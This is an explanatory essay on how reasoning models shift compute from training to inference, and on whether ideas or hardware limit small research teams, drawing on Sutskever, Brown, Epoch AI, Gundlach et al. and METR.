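# Reasoning at inference time: how it moves computing costs out of training, and what that means for small research teams

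## How reasoning models use computing power

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers make one by further training an ordinary language model, usually with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and an algorithm adjusts it based on its scores. OpenAI released an early version of the first publicly available reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

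A reasoning model uses computing power to work through each question. Before o1, developers improved performance mostly by using more computing power during training. Now they, and anyone else who runs a model, can also improve its performance by using more when it answers.

### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens. For OpenAI's models a token averages about three quarters of an English word, according to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), so 500 tokens make roughly a page. The model takes all the text so far, calculates which token should come next, adds that token to the text and starts again.

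A model produces each token by calculating with its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. This calculation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Producing a token takes about two FLOP for each parameter used. Many large models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which for each token use only a fraction of their parameters, called the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active.

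During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and gains broad knowledge. Post-training then makes the model useful, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions. Developers also apply RL at this stage to produce a reasoning model. Training compute is the total FLOP for both stages, which the developer performs once. Inference is running the finished model on a user's question, and it requires compute for every query.

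### Why writing out the steps helps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a word problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Asked how many apples were left, a model that had to answer at once gave 27. With a chain of thought, it first wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, which is the correct answer.

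Those cases differ in two ways. First, the amount of computation behind the answer differs. Every token takes a full pass through the network, so thirty tokens of working add thirty passes before the model answers. Second, the model can reuse its own results. Once it has written the "3", it calculates everything after that from text that includes the "3", just as if the user had typed it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state", meaning a memory that carries a result forward.

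The second difference matters because a single pass can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. Language models are transformers, networks made of a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. A pass can do many computations in parallel, but the number of steps that depend on one another can't exceed the number of layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this limit in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without a chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that fit in a logic circuit of fixed depth. With a chain of T tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, however deep the circuit is.

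They also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition is easy to do in parallel, but the other three (composing permutations, squaring repeatedly, and evaluating a logic circuit) probably have to be done in order. On these, models without a chain of thought needed great depth or failed altogether, while models with one succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold. The theorem covers what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

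A chain of thought might help because of its content, or only because writing it gives the model extra forward passes. Wei and colleagues tested this by prompting a model to write only dots, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed, and it did about as well as with no chain at all. Recent models do get some benefit from the extra passes alone. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately, and it solved 45%. It solved 51% when the prompt included a meaningless count from 1 to 300 before the answer, and 90.6% with 12,000 tokens of real reasoning, so most of the gain still comes from the written steps.

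### One long chain or many samples

A model can use more computing power at inference in two basic ways. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, which leaves room to check a result, drop a failed approach and try another. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces 10 to 20 times as many output tokens with its extended thinking mode as without it. The model can also answer the same question many times independently, and then a vote picks the most common answer or a checker picks the one it scores highest.

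OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reports results for both kinds of selection on the AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. The model averaged 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. The gains from voting level off fairly early, at under 100 samples according to *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 lecture by OpenAI researcher Brown. This makes sense, because once the most common answer is clear, more samples only confirm it, whether or not it is right. A checker can select a correct answer that few samples reach, provided it can identify that answer as correct.

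Researchers disagree about which method gets more out of the same compute. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, compares two methods using a 36-billion-parameter model and 456 hard programming problems. In the first, the model wrote a solution, then repeatedly criticised it and rewrote it in response. In the second, it wrote independent solutions and ranked them by its own judgments. At 160,000 tokens per problem, the first method solved about 49% of the problems and the second about 45%. The rewriting method levelled off at 55%, near 500,000 tokens. Running 16 rewriting chains in parallel raised the score to 61% but used 7.6 million tokens per problem, about fifteen times as many.

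In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result from work at Google DeepMind. On competition mathematics and coding, sampling answers independently worked better than asking a model to answer again after seeing its earlier attempts. The main cause seems to be a lack of exploration. When shown a previous solution, the models spent much less time reasoning and tended to return a similar one. In one chain from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fifth, seventh and eighth attempts contained the same program.

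The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of solutions, but the later rounds of a chain were short (in some set-ups averaging under 2,000 tokens of thinking), so their chains used less compute than the samples that outperformed them. They also used off-the-shelf models, whereas Zhang and colleagues had trained theirs to find and fix its own errors. The kind of task matters too. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3, a Google model, on long step-by-step tasks and gave majority voting and chain of thought the same number of tokens. Majority voting barely improved on the plain model and did far worse than chain of thought, as the theory predicts for tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

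Parallel sampling is faster than writing one long chain, because a model has to write a chain one token after another, while many copies can write separate samples at once. Brown describes the parallel methods as quicker but less compute-efficient.

### What thinking costs next to training

Since each token takes about the same arithmetic, the total compute that a model uses over its life is easy to write down:

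total compute = training compute + (number of queries × tokens per query × 2 × active parameters)

"Tokens per query" includes everything the model writes, including hidden reasoning and discarded samples. Raschka (2025) points out in *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference* that a response twice as long needs twice the compute.

Epoch AI's deliberately high guess for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model before o1, is 100 billion active parameters. At two FLOP per active parameter, a model of that size uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP and a 20,000-token answer about 4 × 10¹⁵. If training took 10²⁵ FLOP, inference would have used as much compute as training after about 100 billion of the shorter answers or 2.5 billion of the longer ones.

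| Tokens per query | FLOP per query | Queries that equal the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (a short answer) | 10¹⁴ | 100 billion |
| 20,000 (a long chain of thought) | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 billion |
| 7.6 million (the largest set-up of Zhang and colleagues) | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 6.6 million |

OpenAI's ChatGPT was receiving about a billion messages a day in early 2025. At that rate, short answers would take 100 days to use as much computation as the training run. If every message led to a 20,000-token chain of reasoning, it would take two and a half days.

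The formula is rough, partly because it counts operations and ignores how quickly chips perform them. Epoch AI assumes chips reach about 10% of their peak speed when serving users and cites 30 to 50% for training. At those rates, an inference FLOP takes three to five times as much chip time as a training FLOP. Measured in chip time, the break-even for short answers therefore drops to about 20 to 33 billion queries.

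In the standard design, the model looks back over all the earlier text for each new token, so this part of the computation grows with the square of the length. The effect is small for chains of moderate length. *Energy Use of AI Inference* estimates that 15 times as many tokens per query raise the median energy use 13-fold, which is close to proportional. At around 100,000 tokens, Zhang and colleagues found that training on single chains took a prohibitive amount of computation, so they turned to many shorter ones. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to read the user's input, which is trivial for a typed question and substantial for a long document.

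How much training compute can be replaced by inference compute is an empirical question, so adding the two terms together doesn't mean that a FLOP of one is worth a FLOP of the other. The developer pays for training whether the model gets one user or a billion, while the cost of inference grows with use. A research group that runs somebody else's finished model pays only for its own queries.

### From prompting to o1

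The idea of using more computing power at inference is older than reasoning models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google got models to write chains of thought without additional training, by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest models they tried. It helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly.

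The original GPT-4 got sharply diminishing returns when users simply asked it to think for longer, according to a 2025 Epoch AI essay on what reasoning models would change. Reinforcement learning (RL) made long chains of reasoning useful. At the launch of o1, OpenAI illustrated this with a two-panel chart in which accuracy on the AIME rises with the compute spent on RL and with the compute spent on thinking at inference. Both compute axes are logarithmic. Roughly speaking, each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, accuracy rises by a similar number of points, so each gain takes far more compute than the last. On the exam, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, which did not have this training.

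Progress sped up after o1's release. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. According to Brown, thinking times have also grown, from seconds for o1 to minutes for its successor o3 and days or weeks for the systems of 2026. He says an ordinary ChatGPT query without reasoning costs less than a cent. In the tests behind Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, set to maximum effort, averaged $6.24 and 19.2 minutes per task, though those tasks are much harder than the average chat message.

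The effect on the field is contested. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in an Epoch AI essay, suggested that if the next large increases in compute go into inference, the economics that favour a handful of giant developers could weaken, "perhaps allowing more room for smaller players in the industry". Epoch AI disagrees. It expects companies to keep splitting their compute about evenly between developing models and serving them, as they did after earlier innovations, and to keep facing the large upfront cost. Ord and Epoch AI were discussing companies, but the same disagreement applies to research. A group that could never pay for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run can now use its own compute to improve the reasoning of a model someone else trained, but it is not settled whether this changes who can do frontier research.

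## The view that ideas now limit research more than hardware

The best-known case for small teams comes from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever helped invent AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. He now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company that has raised $3 billion and doesn't yet have a product.

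### Two bottlenecks

Sutskever describes 2012 to about 2020 as an age of research, when people tried many things to see what worked. Then researchers found scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data and compute. These gave companies a low-risk way to spend money, because buying more of both would reliably produce a better model, while open-ended research might produce nothing. So from 2020 to 2025 everyone did much the same thing, and he thinks the field ended up with more companies than ideas. He expects a return to research because the supply of training text is finite and because he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

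Sutskever says the bottlenecks in research include ideas and the compute and engineering needed to show that they work. In the 1990s researchers had good ideas, but their computers were too small for convincing demonstrations. He thinks computers are now large enough that it is far from obvious that proving an idea takes the biggest ones. AlexNet ran on two GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The 2017 transformer experiments used 8 to 64, which he estimates would be about two of today's. He adds that o1 was arguably not the most compute-heavy project in the world.

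He says more compute still helps anyone who wants to build the best possible system, and that it becomes one of the big differences between companies when they all use the same basic recipe. So a small group might show that a new recipe works, but the companies with the most hardware would then be well placed to make the best version of it.

Patel objected that the transformer didn't win researchers over immediately. They adopted it as it kept working at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel asked how SSI, if it had fifty ideas and less compute than its rivals, could tell the next transformer from an idea that will fail at scale. Sutskever replied that SSI is less far behind on research compute than the headline figures suggest, because the big companies use much of their hardware to serve customers, put many of their researchers on product features, and spread the rest across many projects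 and types of media. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI spends more on experiments each year than SSI has raised in total. Sutskever said that what matters is how the compute is used.

This explains how a company with $3 billion might compete with one that has much more. It's less useful to a university group, which has no large budget to concentrate, and it leaves Patel's question about scale mostly unanswered. The historical examples apply to small groups, but Sutskever chose them from ideas that worked. The figure of 64 GPUs is the most that any one transformer experiment used, so it doesn't show how many experiments there were. He gave no figure for o1, whose developers started from a base model that only a very large training run could produce.

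One kind of idea Sutskever has in mind is a value function, a learned estimate of how well an attempt at a problem is going. In the usual form of RL, a model may take thousands of steps and get a score only at the end, so it learns little from each rollout (one complete attempt) for the compute used. A value function would give feedback earlier, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows it was a mistake without finishing the game. Patel mentioned that the R1 paper, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, suggests such estimates may be hard to learn for long chains of reasoning. Sutskever expects them to work anyway, though he says they would only speed up what RL can already do. An idea like this would help a team with few GPUs by replacing hardware, but a rich lab could adopt it too and stay ahead.

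Ilya Sutskever thinks the larger missing idea concerns generalisation, which is how well a learner handles cases it hasn't seen. A teenager can learn to drive with about ten hours of practice. Evolution might explain that, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement, but it can't have prepared people for mathematics and programming, which they also learn from far less data than models need. He infers that a better learning method exists, though he allows that neurons may do more computing than scientists assume, which would make human learning harder to match. He wouldn't describe the method he has in mind to his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, because researchers no longer discuss every idea openly. Small teams gain less from being able to test ideas cheaply if the best ideas stay secret.

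### Could reasoning models have come earlier?

If ideas are the bottleneck, some breakthroughs should have been possible long before anybody made them. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind o1, believed reasoning models could have arrived about twenty years earlier if researchers had known the right approach.

Brown had seen something like this in poker. According to his 2026 lecture, an annual competition between research groups' bots turned into a contest to build the bigger model. In 2015 his group at Carnegie Mellon University played its bot Claudico against four top professionals for 80,000 hands. Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes). Its successor, Libratus, planned ahead while it played and beat professionals in 2017, when Brown was still a little-known graduate student.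 In a June 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said that in the games he had worked on, thinking before acting helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger.

For language models, though, his own account rules out anything like twenty years. In the same interview he said that reasoning models could have come earlier, but that extra thinking helps only once a pre-trained model has reached a certain level of ability. He thought that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would have gained almost nothing. In 2005 nobody had a language model close to GPT-2. His view fits the threshold of about 100 billion parameters that Wei and colleagues found. OpenAI's GPT-3 passed that threshold in 2020, so for about four years before o1, the base models might have been good enough while the method was missing. The twenty-year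 figure makes more sense for programs that play games, where planning doesn't need a language model.

Researchers did have the general idea during those four years. In late 2021 Brown told Sutskever that AI would need a general way to reason, which he expected would take a long time to find. Sutskever thought finding one might not be so hard, and he and others at OpenAI were already working on it. In February 2023 Brown told Imbue (2023), an AI company with a podcast, that how language models could use extra computation at inference was still an open question. Around October or November 2023 he became convinced that OpenAI had the answer. He later told Sequoia Capital that much of the research behind o1 hadn't worked out and that the route was never clear.

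So researchers spent most of the time finding a version that worked. Brown told Latent Space that they could iterate on experiments more easily as the models became faster and more capable. Ideas and compute are hard to treat as separate bottlenecks here, because OpenAI found the method using models that came from big pre-training runs.

One part of Brown's account supports the view that ideas are the tighter limit. A researcher who thought OpenAI was making too much of the discovery behind o1 left for a competing lab before o1 was announced. Once o1 came out, that lab changed its whole research agenda to focus on reasoning. Even someone who had worked at OpenAI had misjudged the result, and more hardware would not have corrected that. But OpenAI's success also took hardware. Brown credits the company with recognising the early signs and investing heavily in scaling up the work when compute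 was short and had to come from other projects.

### Brown's advice to academics

According to TubeGraph's summary of the December 2024 Unsupervised Learning interview *OpenAI Researcher Noam Brown Unpacks the Full Release of o1*, Brown advised PhD students not to compete with the big labs by adding clever prompts or other tricks that raise performance slightly. He suggested studying new architectures or methods that improve steadily with more data and compute, even if they don't yet beat the best models. He said companies will notice and invest if the trend looks promising.

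Brown had a recent example of tricks becoming useless. Before o1, developers built elaborate systems, or scaffolds, that called models like GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning out of them. Reasoning models could do this when simply given the question, and Brown told Latent Space that the scaffolds often made their answers worse. He expected the scaffolds people were building on top of reasoning models to become useless too. By the time of his 2026 lecture, however, the systems that worked for days or weeks on one problem were scaffolds, so a student who had followed the advice strictly would have missed some useful work.

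Like Sutskever, Brown expects small groups to show that a method works and richer ones to scale it up. But showing a trend still takes compute. If a team trains a model at three sizes, each costing ten times as much as the last, the runs cost 1, 10 and 100 units, so the largest accounts for 90% of the total. Whether the team can afford to show the trend depends on how big the largest model must be to convince others. Patel asked a similar question about SSI.

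By 2026 Brown was putting more weight on the hardware gap. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, he told the researcher Francois Chaubard that many of the most impressive abilities came from scale, and that academia doesn't have enough GPUs. Chaubard had calculated that almost every university except MIT and Harvard had less than one high-end GPU per computer science student. Brown said that if he ran a university he would spend a billion dollars on a cluster, which would quickly attract star professors and students. He also suggested that universities pool their resources, though AI papers usually have only a few authors and it would be hard to credit everyone in a large project.

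He did name some valuable work that needs little compute, especially evaluations, which test what models can do. He said OpenAI gets a lot of value from outside evaluations. But one view in the conversation was that a university could have made only the first version of ARC-AGI, a well-known series of reasoning tests. The second and third versions took more money and attention to detail, and students don't earn PhDs by maintaining benchmarks.

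### Why cheap models might catch up anyway

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that "meek" models, those made on a small, fixed budget, will approach the frontier even if their developers have no better ideas of their own. Each increase in compute improves a model by less than the one before, so a much larger budget eventually gives only a small advantage.

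The argument starts from a scaling law for pre-training:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute in FLOP, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of human text. The 1.7 is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses, because text is never fully predictable. The rest of the loss shrinks by only about 30% for each tenfold increase in compute.

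Suppose that two developers each spend $1,000 on training. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar this comes to 10²⁰ FLOP, so the first term is 0.85 and both models have a loss of 2.55. Each year after that, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP, and better algorithms make each FLOP worth 2.8 times as much. Together these multiply the small developer's effective compute by 3.92 a year, though its budget never changes. The leader gets the same benefits and also raises its budget 3.57-fold each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years, the difference in loss is:

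gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

| Year | Leader's budget | Loss of the $1,000 model | Loss of the leader's model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and then narrows, because the leader's model is already close to the floor of 1.7 while the cheap one is still improving. By year 10 the leader spends 340,000 times as much for an advantage of 0.09. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap peaks after about ten years.

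Gundlach and colleagues find that people who only want to run models catch up faster. By their estimate, someone with a fixed budget per token can run a model about nine times larger each year. A model ten times larger corresponds to a hundred times the training compute, because developers also train larger models on more text. Eventually this user can afford the best model and the gap disappears, provided its developer lets others use it. Data on commercial models fit this. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best overall by 2025. The evidence on training budgets is weaker. Gundlach and colleagues had to use the size of open-weight models as a stand-in for training compute. The gap between small and large models seemed constant or growing, though they call the data inconclusive.

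A loss gap of 0.09 is also larger than it sounds. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 5% error, which of two models predicts better. The observer would need about 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and 30 in year 10, which is still only a sentence or two. The small developer also keeps falling further behind in time, matching the leader's year-5 loss in year 9.7 and the leader's year-10 loss in year 19.3. For a team that wants to do research at the frontier, a nine-year delay matters more than a small difference in loss.

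The result also depends on everyone getting the better algorithms for free. If the leader kept its algorithms secret and the small developer gained only from cheaper hardware, the gap would peak at 0.55 after nearly six years and would still be 0.49 in year 10. In this calculation, cheap models catch up mostly because ideas spread, and Sutskever says some important ideas no longer spread.

Gundlach and colleagues admit that average loss can hide large differences in skill. Arithmetic, for example, makes up so little of human text that it hardly affects the average, even though a model has to learn the rules to predict it. When they convert loss into benchmark scores, the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row. In competitive settings the gap might never close, because opponents look for situations that the other side hasn't learned to handle, and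 a slight edge can decide most contests, as in a running race. A competitor whose compute grows exponentially might therefore keep pulling away, at least until both sides approach perfect play.

They are also unsure whether their result holds for RL, or for models that learn from data they generate themselves. The formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and these methods change what a model learns. They are now a large part of what frontier developers do. Sutskever told Patel that, going by what people post on Twitter, companies already use more compute for RL than for pre-training.

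## The view that hardware still decides who reaches the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues assume that better algorithms become freely available to everyone. The research group Epoch AI doubts that a developer short of compute can rely on this. Its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference by using theirs more efficiently.

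In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A company with less compute can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer users.

### Three ways to close a tenfold gap

A poorer developer could invent better algorithms faster than the leaders do, copy the leaders' inventions, or train its models on the output of the leaders' models. Only inventing can put it ahead, because the other two methods rely on what the leaders already have.

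A new method narrows a richer company's lead only if it helps the poorer company more. Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 1, and a new algorithm doubles what each unit achieves. If both use it, they have the equivalent of 20 and 2 units, and the leader is still ten times ahead. If only the follower uses it, the leader is five times ahead.

There is a reasonable case that companies with less compute invent more. DeepSeek, with far less compute than OpenAI, came up with a way to cut the memory a model needs while it generates text, and with a simpler form of RL that other developers adopted. Scarcity may also encourage risk-taking, because a failed gamble on a small training run costs little, while a company whose runs are many times larger has good reason to stick to a recipe it trusts.

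But testing ideas takes compute, and some ideas are useful only at large scale. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A team limited to the smaller run would see a 10% gain and might sensibly drop the idea. If it published the idea anyway, the leader would gain far more from it. Patel raised this difficulty with Sutskever, and it's the best argument on the hardware side.

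Epoch AI also thinks the rich companies have better researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the difference is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. That record is weaker evidence because both companies had money, staff and hardware, and it's hard to say which mattered. Google was rich when its researchers developed the transformer, but their experiments were small.

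Research teams can clearly copy each other's advances to some extent. Researchers change jobs, talk to people at other labs, and rebuild systems from whatever is public. Knowing that something is possible also helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute.

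However, a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders also copy. They read the academic literature, can study open-weight models, and hire from universities. Epoch AI doesn't think copying makes up for anything like a tenfold difference.

Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's output, favours followers more clearly than any other method, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute needed several-fold for broad ability, and by much more for narrow tasks. But it works less well as the student model shrinks, and benchmarks can overstate how well the student performs in general use. Leaders can also keep their best models to themselves. A company that wants its model to reason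 well in many kinds of situation probably still has to do its own large-scale RL.

If distillation is worth a factor of four, which is one reading of "several", a follower with a tenth of the compute would still be 2.5 times behind. Inventing and copying would have to make up the difference, and Epoch AI doesn't expect either to favour the follower reliably.

It describes its evidence as limited, though, and doesn't rule out a follower catching up, especially after another algorithmic breakthrough as big as reasoning models. Reasoning raised efficiency much more than most innovations do, and for a while every company was rushing to work out how to do it, so compute was a poorer guide than usual to who had the best model. But OpenAI, one of the richest companies, made that breakthrough. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have since trailed the frontier by a roughly constant distance.

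### What companies spend on experiments

If testing ideas is the main expense, companies' spending should reflect it. Denain and Wu (2026) checked this for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. R&D compute is all the compute a developer uses to create models, including for experiments, generating training data, and models it never releases. The final training run produces the released model.

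| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their totals when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP each model took to train:

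cost = FLOP ÷ (GPU's peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

On the chips Denain and Wu assume, running at 25% of peak speed and costing $2 an hour each, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual speed or price. At 35% and $1.50 an hour the same run costs $1.2 million, and at 15% and $3 it costs $5.6 million. They therefore repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

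The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax didn't disclose enough about it for a precise estimate, so Denain and Wu put its training cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. The 12.2% is somewhat too low, because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on researching those models.

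The OpenAI figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI based it on press reports of OpenAI investor documents from September 2024, before the year was over. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research for 2024. The biggest final run was probably GPT-4.5, which is estimated to have used 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost $130 million to $1.2 billion.

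Even so, the general pattern probably holds. For final runs to make up half of the spending, the estimates would have to be five times too low for OpenAI and four times too low for Z.ai. The gap may be smaller in FLOP than in spending, since GPUs sit idle more often during experiments than during a big training run.

OpenAI spent about ten dollars on R&D compute for every dollar on final training runs. This may mean that experiments are the main barrier, and that a team with enough money to train one frontier model would still be far from able to develop one. Alternatively, most of the money may have gone on finding out what works, in which case a follower who already knows could avoid much of the spending.

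If followers skip experiments, they should spend a larger share on final training runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax seems to do this, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude as training data. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive.

The dollar totals support the second reading better than the percentages do. MiniMax spent about 3% as much as OpenAI on R&D compute, and Z.ai about 4%, though the figures cover different periods and the companies make different products. Epoch AI judges that Chinese companies haven't fallen far behind the frontier, so MiniMax and Z.ai can't have repeated most of OpenAI's exploration. They still did some, since each spent over $100 million on compute outside final training runs, more than any ordinary university group could afford.

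### How much compute the leaders have

The gap between the leaders and everyone else has grown since those figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. The estimates include the chips that serve customers.

| Developer | Best estimate, H100 equivalents | 90% range |
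|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI is one of the more certain ones, because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres use. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and adverts to show.

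OpenAI had about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023, so its compute grew 17-fold in two years. In 2025 it used about half for R&D and half for serving customers. This fits Sutskever's point that the big companies' budgets are fragmented, but half of OpenAI's compute is around 870,000 H100 equivalents. A university with 1,000 computer science students and one chip per student, which is more than Chaubard found almost anywhere, would have less than an eight-hundredth of that.

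Hardware doesn't explain the order among the rich companies, though. Having around a million chips seems closer to an entry requirement than a guarantee of reaching the frontier. Meta's lab may have had nearly as much compute as Anthropic, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) agreed to rent one of its main data centres to Anthropic.

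Epoch AI also estimates that these five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which in principle leaves plenty for others to rent. But OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and Anthropic's probably faster, while the world total grows about threefold. If the two companies started with 20% of the world's compute and kept growing at that relative speed, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this only as a naive illustration, since chip factories might not keep up. The two companies' demand has probably already contributed to a rise of about 30% in the price of a GPU-hour in 2026, which small teams also have to pay.

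The growth rate also makes copying harder. If a leader's compute grows fourfold a year, it rises by about 40% in the three months a follower might need to train a copy.

### Buying ideas with compute

The argument about ideas and hardware depends on the two being separate, with people supplying the ideas and companies buying the hardware. If AI systems can do the research, a company can buy ideas too, by running more copies of its best model. Epoch AI says this could widen the gap between rich and poor developers even if the ratio of their compute never changed.

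The best evidence that AI has started to speed up its own development comes from inside Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

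The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main argument.

If the estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model, in which the rate at which a company finds better algorithms depends equally on research labour and on compute for experiments:

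rate of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

With the same experiment compute, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour. Models also improve through more training compute, so Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks algorithmic progress had to become two to three times as fast to double overall progress. That would take four to nine times the labour. She raises this to perhaps ten times, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

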